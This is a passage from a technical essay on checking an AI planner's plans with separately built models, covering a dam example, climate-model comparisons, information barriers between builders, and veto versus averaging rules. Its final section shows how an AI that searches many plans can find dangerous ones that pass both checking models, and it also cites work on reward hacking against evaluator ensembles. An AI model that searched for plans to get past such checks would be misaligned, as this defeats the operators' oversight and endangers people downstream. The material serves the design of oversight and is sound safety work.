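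### Deriving the coarse model or building it separately

The easiest way to make a coarse model agree with a detailed one is to derive it from the detailed one. Someone could run the simulator a thousand times, notice that three open gates always release 1.5 million an hour, and write a water balance with that figure. Like the Petri net translated from a water balance, the result would leave out stuck gates, and it would also copy any programming mistakes in the simulator. If the simulator's code counted one of the three gates twice, the derived model would use a release of 2 million an hour, and both models would give a highest total of 92 million instead of 98 million.

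Machine learning has made this kind of copying very accurate. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes a neural network that learned to reproduce a detailed climate model. In a climate with three times the usual carbon dioxide, a condition absent from its training data, the network's average results were 54 to 96 per cent closer to the detailed model's than those of the detailed model run on a coarser grid. This comparison is with the detailed model rather than the real climate, and the network has presumably learned that model's errors too.

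*Multi-resolution modelling* means building one model, or a family of models, to describe the same thing at several levels of detail. Davis and Bigelow's ideal is to calibrate the members of such a family against one another using all available knowledge. For example, detailed runs can supply numbers for the coarse model, and historical experience can set limits on the detailed model's results. This suits someone who wants the best single answer, but it spreads false assumptions between models along with true ones, as discussion between their builders does.

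Davis and Bigelow judge two models consistent if they give approximately the same results for the purpose at hand. Like the simulation relation, their test compares the result of running the detailed model and then summarising the outcome with the result of summarising the starting point and then running the coarse model. But it requires only approximate agreement, whereas the simulation relation requires the coarse model to cover everything the detailed one does. A small numerical difference can still matter, since a total of 98 million means a full reservoir and a total of 104 million, only 6 per cent higher, means a flood.

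Building the models separately avoids copied errors but makes disagreements harder to explain. The gap between 98 and 104 could be due to the gates, the inflow, a different definition of storage, or a bug. Davis and Bigelow report that models not designed together, such as the US military models they list, are very difficult to calibrate to one another. In an earlier report, *An Introduction to Variable-Resolution Modeling and Cross-Resolution Model Connection*, Davis (1993) warned that such models may run when connected without analysts being able to understand the results.

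For the dam, the model builders can work separately first and look for the causes of any disagreement afterwards. The coarse model has only a few numbers, so they can change one at a time to match the simulator. Setting the release to 1.5 million an hour brings the coarse model's result from 104 down to 98, which shows that the gates account for the whole difference, and someone can then inspect them. But the operator should keep the original models for vetoing plans, because the adjusted coarse model no longer accounts for the stuck gate.

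### Simple and detailed climate models

Climate scientists have used both kinds of model for decades. An *energy balance model* treats the planet as one or a few bodies that warm up when they take in more energy than they give off. A *general circulation model* divides the atmosphere, and usually the ocean, into a grid and calculates winds, clouds and currents. A common energy balance model has just two equations:

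$$C\frac{dT}{dt}=F+\lambda T-\varepsilon\gamma(T-T_0),\qquad C_0\frac{dT_0}{dt}=\gamma(T-T_0)$$

T is the surface warming and T₀ the deep-ocean warming. F is the *forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap. The feedback λ is negative and describes how much more energy the planet loses to space as it warms. C and C₀ are heat capacities, γ sets how fast heat moves into the deep ocean, and ε adjusts for how that movement affects the feedback.

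Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 old projections with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observed temperature trend. Fourteen were consistent after allowing for wrong guesses about future forcing, which depends on human behaviour as well as physics. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than predicting no change. Averaging the published scores by type of model gives:

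| Type of model | Projections | Score for warming over time | Score for warming relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy balance, 1970–1981 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Energy balance, tuned to general circulation models | 3 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| General circulation, 1988–1993 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The detailed models were no better than the simple ones at this task. But three of their four projections come from a single model run with different emissions scenarios, and forcing rose too fast in two of those scenarios, so the 0.56 is not a fair measure of their physics. Global average temperature is also the quantity an energy balance should predict best. The table doesn't cover local rainfall, which a dam operator would care about and an energy balance model can't predict.

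Five of the study's simple models from the 1970s warmed too readily for a given forcing, probably because they all left out the time the ocean takes to absorb heat. Four of the five still got the temperature trend about right, because they also left out every influence except carbon dioxide and so had too little forcing. Checking these models against one another would have shown reassuring agreement despite the shared omission. A detailed model that simulated the ocean would have been a better check.

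In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, one of the study's co-authors, argues that the success of both kinds should raise confidence that current models are right mostly for the right reasons. The cancelling omissions weaken that argument somewhat. The two kinds were also not fully separate, because most of the earliest energy balance models took their estimate of the planet's long-run sensitivity to carbon dioxide from more detailed models. A mistake in that estimate would have affected both.

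Later studies have measured how well a simple model copies a detailed one. *Errors in simple climate model emulations* (Jackson, Maycock, Andrews and colleagues, 2022) calibrated the two-equation model to each of eight general circulation models. Some of its temperatures were off by more than 0.5°C in a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario. For two of the detailed models, errors in the response to greenhouse gases and to aerosols partly cancelled, which made the copy look more accurate than it was. A close match in one period did not guarantee a match in another.

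*Evaluating Physical Climate Model Emulators for Global Warming Projections* (Nayak, Armour and Battisti, 2025) calibrated the same simple model to the simulated past of four detailed models and compared their projections for the end of this century. Three of the simple model's projections matched well on average, and the fourth was about 0.4°C too cool. One of the good matches hid two errors that offset each other. Correcting the simple model's feedback alone lowered its warming by 0.19°C, while correcting its rate of ocean heat uptake alone raised it by 0.14°C.

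The simple model's main omission is that its feedback hardly changes over time, whereas in the detailed models the feedback weakens as the pattern of warming shifts. But the latest generation of detailed models has on average warmed more in recent decades than was observed, and fails to reproduce where the warming occurred. For its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore calibrated simple models to observations instead of to the detailed models. Nayak and colleagues warn that this could make projections too low if the feedback weakens in future.

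So the detailed models may be too warm and the simple ones too cool, for different reasons. An operator would hope for this kind of difference, but nobody will know for decades which projections were right. As with the epidemic models, the difference would also help less with a veto than with an average, because nearly all the vetoes would come from the warmer models.

None of these studies measures how often a simple and a detailed model are wrong about the same case. Hausfather and colleagues scored each projection separately, over different periods and with different forcings. Jackson, Nayak and their colleagues measured distance from another model, not from the real climate. There is therefore little evidence that a difference in abstraction level reduces shared error, and most of it comes from examples like the missing ocean.

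Rivers would be a better test case because floods are frequent and, as with the weather, the outcome is soon known. *Overall distributed model intercomparison project results* compared twelve models with measured streamflow and with *lumped* simulations, which treat a whole catchment as one unit. It also calculated statistics for individual storms. With data like these, a researcher could count the storms in which a lumped model and a detailed one both underestimated the peak flow, and compare that with the count for two detailed models.

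## Keeping information from the builders

Two builders can use different mathematics, data and levels of detail and still both read the maintenance memo claiming that the dam's gates never jam. A rule that kept the memo from one of them would be an *information barrier*, which stops a builder from seeing some shared material or the other builder's work. Most of what builders share is true, though, so every barrier also risks withholding true information.

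### How one error reaches two builders

Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, doubt that a manager can stop every flow of information between teams. Developers often have similar educations and use the same reference books, and amendments to the specification go to all of them. An operator who commissions two dam models has at least six channels to think about:

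| Channel | What a barrier withholds | What the barrier costs |
|---|---|---|
| Common brief | The other builder's description of the dam and the task | Someone has to write a second brief, and the two may define an overflow differently |
| Corrections and clarifications | Answers to the other builder's questions | A builder who didn't ask keeps the mistake |
| Libraries and reference works | A standard spillway routine or handbook | Builders write their own and make new mistakes |
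| Test cases | The past floods used to test the other model | Each model gets fewer tests, or the operator has to find more cases |
| Training | Nothing, once the builder has learned it; the operator can only choose builders with different training | Fewer candidates, who may be less able |
| Direct contact | The other builder's drafts and ideas | Neither builder can catch the other's mistakes |

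The brief probably matters most, since gaps and ambiguities in the specification caused most of the shared mistakes in Bishop's review of software experiments. Corrections are the most awkward channel, because they can spread errors as well as remove them. If one builder asks how fast a gate opens and the operator sends both builders the answer, the other may also start to assume that gates always open. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) mentions a worse case, in which a manager sends every team the same wrong instruction and all their programs fail on the demands it affects.

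### What counts as isolation

The earlier formulas for joint failure took the probability that two isolated builders both produce models that fail on a fixed demand x to be θ_A(x)θ_B(x). This step rests on what Salako and Strigini call the *independent sampling assumption*, that which model one builder produces, out of all those it might have produced, has no bearing on which model the other produces.

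Builders can satisfy this assumption and still have the same blind spots, such as the landslides in the earlier example. What violates the assumption is a *common influence*, an event that affects both builders and could have turned out differently, such as the wording of a correction. Let θ_{A;e}(x) be the difficulty of x for builder A when the influence E has the value e, and let θ_A(x) be its average over all the values E might take. Then

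$$\theta_{AB}(x)=\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)+\mathrm{Cov}_E\big(\theta_{A;E}(x),\,\theta_{B;E}(x)\big)$$

where θ_AB(x) is the probability that both models fail on x. Averaging over demands gives Littlewood and Miller's formula with one extra term:

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A]E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)+E\big[\mathrm{Cov}_E(\theta_{A;E},\theta_{B;E})\big]$$

The middle term arises because both models face the same night, and the last because both builders worked under the same influence. If the last covariance is positive for gate faults and the first model fails on one, the correction was probably a bad one, and the other builder received it too.

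A shared circumstance counts as a common influence only if it is still uncertain. Salako gives the example of education. If the operator has already hired two builders, their schooling is settled, and any errors it causes are part of their difficulty functions. If the operator has not yet chosen the university from which both will come, schooling is a common influence, and the extra term applies.

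### Correcting an error in the brief

In the earlier dam example, half of equation models fail on gate faults. Suppose they fail because the brief describes the gates as always available, and half of builders believe it. One builder asks about the gates, and the operator sends both builders a correction. The correction is clear nine times in ten, and then only 5 per cent of builders get gate faults wrong. It is misleading one time in ten, perhaps because it implies that gates jam only in freezing weather, and then 90 per cent of builders get gate faults wrong.

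A single model now fails on a gate fault with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135. Both fail with probability 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.083.

| On a gate fault | One model fails | Both fail | Second fails if the first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| One correction, sent to both | 0.135 | 0.083 | 0.62 |
| Two corrections, written separately | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.135 |

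The common correction makes the builds less separate, since a failure of one model is now a stronger sign that the other will fail. But it cuts joint failures on gate faults by two thirds. Over all demands, including storms, the probability of joint failure drops from 0.013 to 0.0047, slightly lower than the operator achieved earlier by mixing formalisms.

With these figures, the correction makes the pair worse off if it is misleading more than 31 per cent of the time, but each model by itself still benefits until that rate reaches 53 per cent. Between those two rates, both builders would be right to welcome the correction, even though it makes the pair more likely to clear a dangerous plan.

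### Why Boeing wrote one program

Boeing faced a similar choice with the 777, an airliner whose pilots steer through computers. *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes triple redundancy in the plane's computing, electrical power, hydraulic power and communication paths. But Boeing decided not to have separate teams write different versions of the application software. Garlington (1996), an engineer writing in an online discussion, recalled that Boeing used one source code with three compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. That would guard against a faulty compiler but not a mistake in the source code.

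Salako and Strigini trace Boeing's reasoning to Yeh's paper. According to this argument, diverse software is effective only if the teams work in strict isolation, but isolation impedes communication within the development team and so makes the whole system less dependable. Engineers who can't freely question the people who wrote the requirements are less likely to discover that a requirement is wrong.

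The table above shows that this can be a good argument. A single model whose builder receives the correction fails on 13.5 per cent of gate faults, while two strictly isolated models, whose builders never receive it, fail together on 25 per cent. If those were the only options, the operator should commission one model and place no limits on communication.

Salako and Strigini reply that isolation is a matter of degree. Two builders who receive the same correction but have no other contact fail together on only 8.3 per cent of gate faults, which is better than either extreme. Whether partial isolation would also have been better for the 777 depends on how much communication would have improved each program and how many errors it would have spread, neither of which can be calculated from their theory.

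### Three theorems about separation

The sizes of these effects are usually unknown, but Salako and Strigini prove three theorems about which of two arrangements has the lower average probability of joint failure when either model in a pair may veto.

The theorem on *decoupling* similar builds applies when both builders work in statistically the same way and share a finite number of influences that are independent of one another. If the manager replaces one common influence with two separate ones, each drawn from the same distribution as the original, the pair fails together no more often than before, on average. This is because when both builders respond to an influence in the same way, the covariance in the formula for θ_AB(x) is a variance, which can't be negative, and decoupling removes it. In the example, having two people write separate corrections reduces joint failure on gate faults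 from 0.083 to 0.018, while each model is as good as before.

The manager has to replace the influence, because just removing it can do harm. Without any correction, joint failure goes back up to 0.25. Salako suggests a test for whether decoupling is possible. Someone on one team should be unable to tell from that team's work whether the other team shares the influence. Separate corrections can pass this test, but a joint meeting fails it because the participants know they are meeting the other team.

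If the builders work in different ways, decoupling is still at least as good as long as the influence never tends to help one while hurting the other. Formally, the covariance must be zero or positive on every demand and for all values of the other influences. Salako and Strigini give the example of a deadline that the client may move. Less time makes every demand harder for both teams, so the condition holds. An operator could decouple the deadlines by commissioning the two dam models separately, but this is hard to do without changing something else. For example, buying one model ready-made would free it from the deadline but might also make it a worse model of this particular dam.

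The remaining theorem extends an earlier result to builders who share influences. If two methods do equally well when each is paired with itself, one model of each is still at least as good as two models from the same method. The proof again uses the square of θ_A − θ_B, but averages it over influences as well as demands. So an operator who can't keep two builders apart still has a reason to give them different methods.

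None of the theorems covers builders who send each other questions or suggestions. Salako and Strigini give no general rule for when such messages help, because that depends on whether the messages remove more errors than they spread.

### Sharing test cases

Popov and Littlewood had already analysed one common influence in detail, the cases that engineers use to test both programs. They assume that testers notice every failure and that programmers fix its cause without adding new mistakes. Let ξ(x,t) be the fraction of programs that still fail on demand x after testing with the set of cases t, and let ζ(x) be its average over all the sets the testers might have chosen. Two programs tested on separately chosen sets both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If they share a set, the probability is

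$$\zeta(x)^2+\mathrm{Var}_t\big(\xi(x,t)\big)$$

The variance is at most 0.25. It reaches that value if, for example, every untested dam model leaves out jammed gates and half of the possible test sets would reveal this fault. Two models tested on separate sets then both keep the fault a quarter of the time, while two tested on the same set both keep it half the time.

Both builders could use all the available test cases instead of dividing them. Any fault that remains in both models after all the tests would also have remained if each model had been tested on only its own share. On Popov and Littlewood's assumptions, pooling the cases therefore can't make the pair worse, and it usually makes each model better. They recommend separate sets when new cases take little effort to generate but a lot to run.

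The reverse is usually true for a dam model. The computer can rerun a past flood as often as the builder likes, but few floods have well-recorded outcomes. The operator should probably give both builders every case, apart from any held back to assess the finished models. But the assumption about perfect fixing is generous, because a builder may adjust a few numbers until the model reproduces the known floods without finding out what was wrong with it.

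### When a link is better than isolation

If a common influence helps one builder on the demands where it hinders the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better with the influence than without it. Salako and Strigini suggest that a manager could create such an influence by letting the builders choose their own algorithms but requiring the choices to differ.

The dam's two formalisms illustrate this, since equation models do better in storms and discrete-event models on gate faults. Suppose that builders have no preference and choose a formalism by tossing a coin. On nights with a storm or a gate fault, the results are:

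| How the builders choose | One model fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One toss decides for both | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Each tosses a coin in isolation | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| One tosses, and the other must use the other formalism | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Each model is equally good in all three arrangements. On a gate fault, for instance, the difficulty is 0.5 or 0.1 with equal chance, so its variance is 0.04. A common toss adds this variance to the 0.09 for isolated builders, and a rule that the choices must differ subtracts it. Perfect isolation falls between the two because isolated builders choose the same formalism half the time.

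An operator could get the same result by assigning the formalisms at the start. The idea is more useful for choices that come up later. If one builder decides after a month to take inflow from the river gauge, the operator can tell the second builder to use a different source. The second builder learns almost nothing about the first one's work, and the two still never meet. Salako and Popov and Littlewood both point out that it is much harder to think of test cases with the same effect, because a set of tests that exposes a fault in one program is likely to expose similar faults in the other.

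### Climate models without barriers

Climate modellers have never tried to keep their models separate. They publish their methods, share code and build new models from old ones. This is a sensible way to do science, and it makes climate models good evidence of what happens when information passes freely between teams.

Related climate models produce similar output. Masson and Knutti's *Climate model genealogy* (2011) grouped models by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. Models resembled each other strongly if they came from the same institution, used versions of the same atmospheric component, or were successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman's *Climate model genealogy* (2013) extended the family tree to the models of CMIP5, the fifth round of an international project in which modelling centres run the same experiments.

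*Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) traces the ancestry of climate models' code. The study covers 167 models from 38 centres, according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's *Science Brief 42* (2024). Kuma and colleagues sort these models into 12 main families and find that members of a family often have similar climate properties. Counting centres would therefore greatly overestimate the number of separate attempts.

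Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many separate models a collection of 24 was really worth. For 35 quantities, such as rainfall and wind, they mapped each model's errors against observations from 1979 to 1999 and correlated the maps for every pair of models. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of the resulting table of correlations, the effective number is

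$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{M^2}{\sum_{i,j}r_{ij}^2}$$

where r_ij is the correlation between the errors of models i and j. The formula gives 24 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the maps are identical. (Because it squares the correlations, it is more generous than the earlier formula for averages. If every correlation were 0.4, this one would give 5.1 and the earlier one 2.4.)

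The 24 models were equivalent to three to four independent models. Pennell and Reichler put more emphasis on a higher estimate, 7.5 to 9 depending on the method, obtained by removing the error pattern shared by all the models. Removing the shared pattern is reasonable for studying how models are related, but the lower figure is more relevant to an operator, for whom an error common to every model is the most dangerous kind.

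Nine pairs of models were especially similar, and each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But when Pennell and Reichler dropped six models that had such a close relative, the effective number rose by less than 10 per cent. Obvious copying therefore explains little of the similarity. Pennell and Reichler point to similar grids, numerical schemes and approximations as likely causes, which modellers can pick up from the scientific literature without sharing any code. Some places may also be hard for any model to simulate, and keeping information from the builders would not change that.

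A ban on sharing code might therefore have added little diversity, while forcing each centre to rewrite much working software. The evidence is not conclusive, because Kuma's families suggest that code has spread beyond the nine obvious pairs. The models are also old, and errors in simulating the present climate may not carry over to predictions of how it will change.

Climate scientists now mostly try to correct for common ancestry after the models are built. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that giving related models less weight has shown promise for specific applications, but that researchers still disagree on how to use present-day observations to narrow projections in general. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) groups 51 simulations by the 37 models that produced them, so that a model with many simulations doesn't count too heavily,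 but this doesn't adjust for code that different models share. Reweighting also can't recover a danger that every model leaves out, so an operator who wants separate models has to arrange for that before the builders start.

### Barriers between AI builders

With AI builders, the operator can put up some barriers almost for free, but each blocks a different channel:

| Barrier | What it blocks | Evidence |
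|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | Direct contact | AI programs written in separate attempts still often fail together; none of the experiments above compared them with programs written in one conversation |
| Different prompts | Shared instructions on how to approach the task | Little effect in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment |
| Different base models | Habits particular to one AI model | The largest effect in the same experiment, though some mistakes occur across companies |
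| Separate pretraining text | False beliefs that many AI systems learned from the same sources | Apparently untested in language models |

Nogueira and colleagues changed how they asked the AI systems to think but gave every system the same problem statement, so their result for prompts doesn't cover cases where the problem statements differ. In the dam example, this would be like telling one builder to be unconventional while giving both builders the brief with the false sentence about the gates. An experiment with separately written briefs would be more informative, especially if some contained errors.

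AI builders can also share information even when they work in separate conversations. If one AI system manages the project and writes the instructions for two others, its misunderstandings reach both of them. Two AI builders that search the web may find the same page about the dam, and builders that can read a common project folder may find each other's drafts. The operator has to check what each system can access, as well as whether the two exchange messages.

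If the operator picks one AI system to build both models, that choice is a common influence on them. The decoupling theorem supports picking a system for each builder separately, by the same procedure. By the reasoning in the coin example, requiring the two systems to differ should usually be better still, unless one of them is much worse. The systems' training is fixed once the operator has chosen them. If both learned that spillway formulas hold at any water level, they will make that mistake however carefully the operator separates their conversations.

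People can't forget a memo once they have read it, but the operator can give an AI system the maintenance memo in one conversation and leave it out of another, then compare the two models. If only the model built without the memo includes jammed gates, somebody should check the gates.

With human builders, the operator can delay the memo instead of withholding it permanently. Each builder first lists everything that might go wrong at the dam, then reads the memo and gives a reason for every item they remove from the list. The builders still get the true information in the memo, and the operator has a record of anything they left out because of it.

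## Comparing the models' answers and testing for shared error

Someone has to compare the finished models' answers, however carefully the operator separates the two builders. A water balance and a Petri net have no variables in common, so nobody can compare them line by line. The operator can instead choose one question, such as whether the reservoir will overflow within 12 hours if the AI's plan goes ahead, and translate each model's output into an answer.

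### Turning different outputs into one verdict

For the original dam, which has room for another 6 million cubic metres, the translations might look like this:

| Model | What it produces | How it yields a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equation | A curve of storage over time | Block the plan if storage rises by more than 6 million within 12 hours |
| Plain Petri net | Every state the dam could reach, without times | Block the plan if any state has more than 6 tokens of new water |
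| Probabilistic program | A probability of overflow | Block the plan if the probability exceeds an agreed limit |
| Agent-based simulation | Thousands of simulated nights | Block the plan if too many of them end in an overflow |

Each translation involves choices. The probabilistic program described earlier gave an overflow probability of about 2 in 100,000 for a quiet night, which is a veto if the limit is one in a million and a clearance if the limit is one in a thousand. The Petri net has no clock, so unless the translator limits how much water can arrive in 12 hours, the net will veto plans that would not cause an overflow until next week.

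Translation can also create spurious disagreements. If one model predicts a rise of 5.98 million and another 6.01 million, they give opposite verdicts even though their predictions about the dam are nearly the same. Littlewood and colleagues note that some recorded disagreements between redundant programs in safety-critical systems may have been spurious, because the programs involved were correct. Recording the predicted rise next to each verdict helps identify such cases.

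An error in the question itself is a bigger danger, because every model has to answer it and, as with the landslides, adding more models doesn't help. For example, opening both gates at once might keep the reservoir well below the top but flood the town with the released water. If the question is only whether the reservoir will overflow, both models will correctly answer no. The question might also rely on an outdated figure. Silt may have reduced the spare room from 6 million to 5 million since the last survey. If every translation uses the old figure, even two perfect models will predict no overflow from a plan that raises storage by 5.5 million.

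An operator can reduce this risk by asking each builder to list the outcomes that would count as a disaster before anyone writes the common question. Two people can then write the translations separately and test them on plans known to cause a flood.

Models that produce scores rather than verdicts also need a common scale. *Reward models*, for example, score an AI system's answers by how much people would like them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. One model might score two answers at 1 and 3 and another at 101 and 103, even though their preferences are identical. The lower of the two models' scores would then always come from the first model. The researchers avoid this by training every model to keep its scores close to zero overall.

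### What each rule costs

Two models that each wrongly block 5 per cent of safe plans together block between 5 and 10 per cent under the either-may-veto rule. If their false alarms are independent, both models block the same 0.25 per cent of safe plans, so the total is 5 + 5 − 0.25 = 9.75 per cent. Five such independent models block 23 per cent, and ten block 40 per cent. The less the models' false alarms overlap, the more safe plans they block between them, which is a drawback of using different models.

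Dangerous plans are presumably rare, so most vetoes will be mistaken. If one plan in a thousand is dangerous, two models with independent false alarms will block about 97 safe plans and at most one dangerous plan. A veto should therefore send the plan to a person for review with little disruption, rather than trigger an emergency.

A majority vote raises fewer false alarms, but it can miss a danger that only one model includes, and forcing the models to differ can make the vote less reliable. Averaging has a similar weakness. For the larger dam, which holds 100 million cubic metres, one model predicted a peak of 98 million and another, which allowed for a stuck gate, predicted 104 million. If a third model also leaves out stuck gates and so predicts 95 million, the average is 99 million. The plan would then pass under averaging or a majority vote, and only the veto would block it.

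Averaging *probabilities* works differently if the limit is strict. If one model gives an overflow no chance and the second gives it one in a thousand, the average is 5 in 10,000, which is 500 times a limit of one in a million. The second model then blocks the plan almost as surely as a veto would.

Experiments with AI evaluators tend to favour simple averages. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean of several reward models' scores usually did about as well as any other rule, and that the minimum did worse. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared six rules on school mathematics problems and found that none clearly beat the mean at picking correct answers. But these experiments measure the average quality of the chosen answers, so they aren't evidence against a veto for an operator who would accept a hundred wasted plans to avoid one flood.

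### Disagreement and agreement

When two models give opposite answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. The operator should keep the plan on hold and first look for a fault in the translation, such as different units or time limits. If there isn't one, staff can trace the disagreement to an assumption, as with the coarse and detailed models, and settle the matter by inspecting the dam. If they instead choose the model that seems more plausible, they may dismiss the only one that includes the danger.

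Agreement is harder to interpret. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of demands on which each model gives a wrong verdict, p_AB the share on which both do, and d the share on which they disagree. Adding p_A and p_B counts each joint error twice, so

$$p_A+p_B=d+2\,p_{AB}$$

The operator can observe only d, the rate at which the models disagree. If d is 8 per cent, each model might be wrong on 4 per cent of demands, never at the same time, or each might be wrong on 10 per cent, with both wrong on 6 per cent. The operator can't tell which is true from the verdicts alone.

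Afrin and Shihab prove the same thing for scores. If every evaluator rates an answer two points too high, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and the evaluators were accurate. Without outside evidence or further assumptions, no analysis of the scores or the differences between them can reveal an error that all the evaluators share.

How much a second model clearing a plan should reassure an operator depends on how often the two models make the same errors. Suppose one plan in a thousand is dangerous, and each model clears 95 per cent of safe plans and 10 per cent of dangerous ones. Among plans that one model clears, about 11 in 100,000 are dangerous. If the second model's errors are independent of the first's, that falls to about 1 in 100,000 among plans that both clear. If the second model also clears eight out of ten of the dangerous plans that the first one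 clears, it falls only to about 9 in 100,000.

Turkmen and colleagues give the example of a medical exam question about whether material moves along nerve fibres in both directions, which it does. A group of AI models averaging 81 per cent accuracy got it wrong because almost all the GPT models in the group made the same mistake, but a mixed group averaging 72 per cent got it right.

### Estimating shared error when the truth is seldom known

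The most direct outside evidence is a set of past floods that the operator has held back from the builders. If two models each misjudge 6 of 40 floods, and 4 of the 6 are the same, they clearly share errors, since chance alone would produce about one joint error. Holding events back is harder with AI builders, whose training data may include accounts of any well-known flood, so the operator should use floods that happened after the training ended or that appear only in private records. Past floods also test only the gate settings that people used, and the AI may propose very different ones.

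Errors in the flood records can look like errors that the models share. If a gauge recorded a peak 1 million too high, every accurate model will seem 1 million too low. Suppose two models' errors each have a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.5 between them, and the records' errors have a variance of 0.5. Measuring against the records raises each variance to 1.5 and the covariance to 1, so the correlation appears to be 0.67 instead of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab show that a second record fixes this if its errors are unrelated to the first's. The operator measures one model's errors against the gauge and the other's against, say, high-water marks on buildings, and the records' errors then cancel out of the covariance on average. However, the guarantee that Afrin and Shihab built on this idea was uninformative with their 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that a useful one would need about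 100,000.

Another approach is to insert faults into the models deliberately. Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, observe that safety-critical programs fail too rarely for engineers to learn from real failures how often a particular pair will fail together. They insert faults into each program separately, record where it then fails, and use the two patterns to estimate the probability of joint failure. An operator could make fifty faulty copies of each dam model, with a wrong gate capacity in one copy and a missing repair crew in another. For each dangerous plan, the operator would find the share of each model's faulty copies that approve it, then multiply the two shares to estimate the probability that both models would approve it.

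This shows whether mistakes in the two models would tend to do harm on the same nights. It doesn't show whether the builders tend to make the same mistakes, and it can't test for something both models leave out, such as a landslide. Planted faults may also be less alike than real ones. Among the experiments mentioned earlier, two methods had opposite difficulties only in the one with planted errors.

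To test the builders instead of the models, the operator could have someone write a detailed simulator of an imaginary dam and hide several dangers in it. The builders would get only the documents and measurements that a real dam would provide. Because the simulator determines which dangers are real, the operator can count exactly how often two builders overlook the same one. With AI builders, the operator could run hundreds of trials. The main weakness is that whoever writes the simulator has to think of the dangers, and an AI author may have the same blind spots as the AI builders.

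Some errors are detectable even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, more inflow can't lower the peak, and closing a gate can't empty the reservoir faster. If both models break such a rule on the same demand, both are wrong there.

### How many tests are enough

The earlier figure of about 4,600 failure-free demands, for 99 per cent confidence in a failure probability below one in a thousand, comes from a short calculation. A system that fails on one demand in a thousand passes n independent demands in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ, and the test has to be long enough that this is at most 1 per cent:

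$$0.999^n\le 0.01 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999}\approx 4{,}603$$

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a reactor protection system whose owner agreed to run 5,000 simulated demands on this basis.

If the system fails during the test and engineers fix the fault, Littlewood and Wright argue against starting the same test again, because even a poor system will eventually pass if it gets enough attempts. They calculate how many further demands the system should pass, giving no credit for the repair. It should pass another 6,634 after a failure on the first demand, 5,635 after a failure on the 1,000th, and 2,033 after a failure at the end of the original test.

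They also warn against treating a system that has passed as if its failure probability were one in a thousand. If every failure probability was equally plausible beforehand, a system that has passed 4,602 demands has about a 93 per cent chance of passing another 365. For a dam with one demand a night, that means about a 7 per cent chance of at least one failure within a year.

The reactor test relied on two conditions that are hard to meet for a world model. The simulated emergencies had to be representative of real ones, and the testers had to be able to tell whether the system responded correctly. A reactor protection system should shut the reactor down in every such emergency, so the right response is known. For a dam plan, the right verdict depends on what the river would do. If a simulator supplies the answer, the test compares the two models with a third one, which may have the same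 errors.

Concentrating on dangerous cases reduces the number of tests needed. If the operator is sure that at most one demand in a hundred involves a dangerous plan, the pair needs to miss fewer than one in ten of those to stay below one in a thousand overall. By the same formula, 44 dangerous cases without a joint false clearance would support that with 99 per cent confidence. But the 44 cases must be a fair sample of the dangers the dam will face, including those nobody has thought of.

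### When an AI searches for plans that pass

All these tests assume that demands arise by chance, whereas a planning AI looks for plans that pass. Suppose that tonight one possible plan in a thousand is dangerous but passes the first model, and one in 10,000 is dangerous but passes both. Suppose too that these plans produce more electricity than any safe plan, perhaps because they keep the reservoir fuller. An AI that tries plans at random and submits the most productive one that passes will submit a dangerous plan whenever it has come across one:

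| Plans the AI tries | Dangerous plan submitted, one model | Dangerous plan submitted, two models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

The second model makes it ten times rarer for both models to wrongly clear a dangerous plan, but the AI can cancel that by trying ten times as many plans, or fewer with a better search method. The second model gives lasting protection only on nights when no dangerous plan passes both models.

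For averaged scores, Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how far search can inflate the result. If the combined error has variance v and no constant bias, and is no more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, the best-scoring of K candidates is overrated on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

If each model's prediction of spare room in the reservoir has an error with a standard deviation of 1 million cubic metres, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5 between models, the limit for one model and a thousand plans is 3.7 million cubic metres. Averaging ten models lowers it to 2.8 million. If the AI then searches a million plans, the limit rises to 3.9 million, which is higher than it was with one model and a thousand plans. The logarithm makes the limit grow slowly as the number of plans increases, which is reassuring for ordinary errors. However, the error from leaving out a landslide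 doesn't fit the assumption about extremes, and the result covers an AI that learns from earlier verdicts only if the errors still meet that assumption as it learns.

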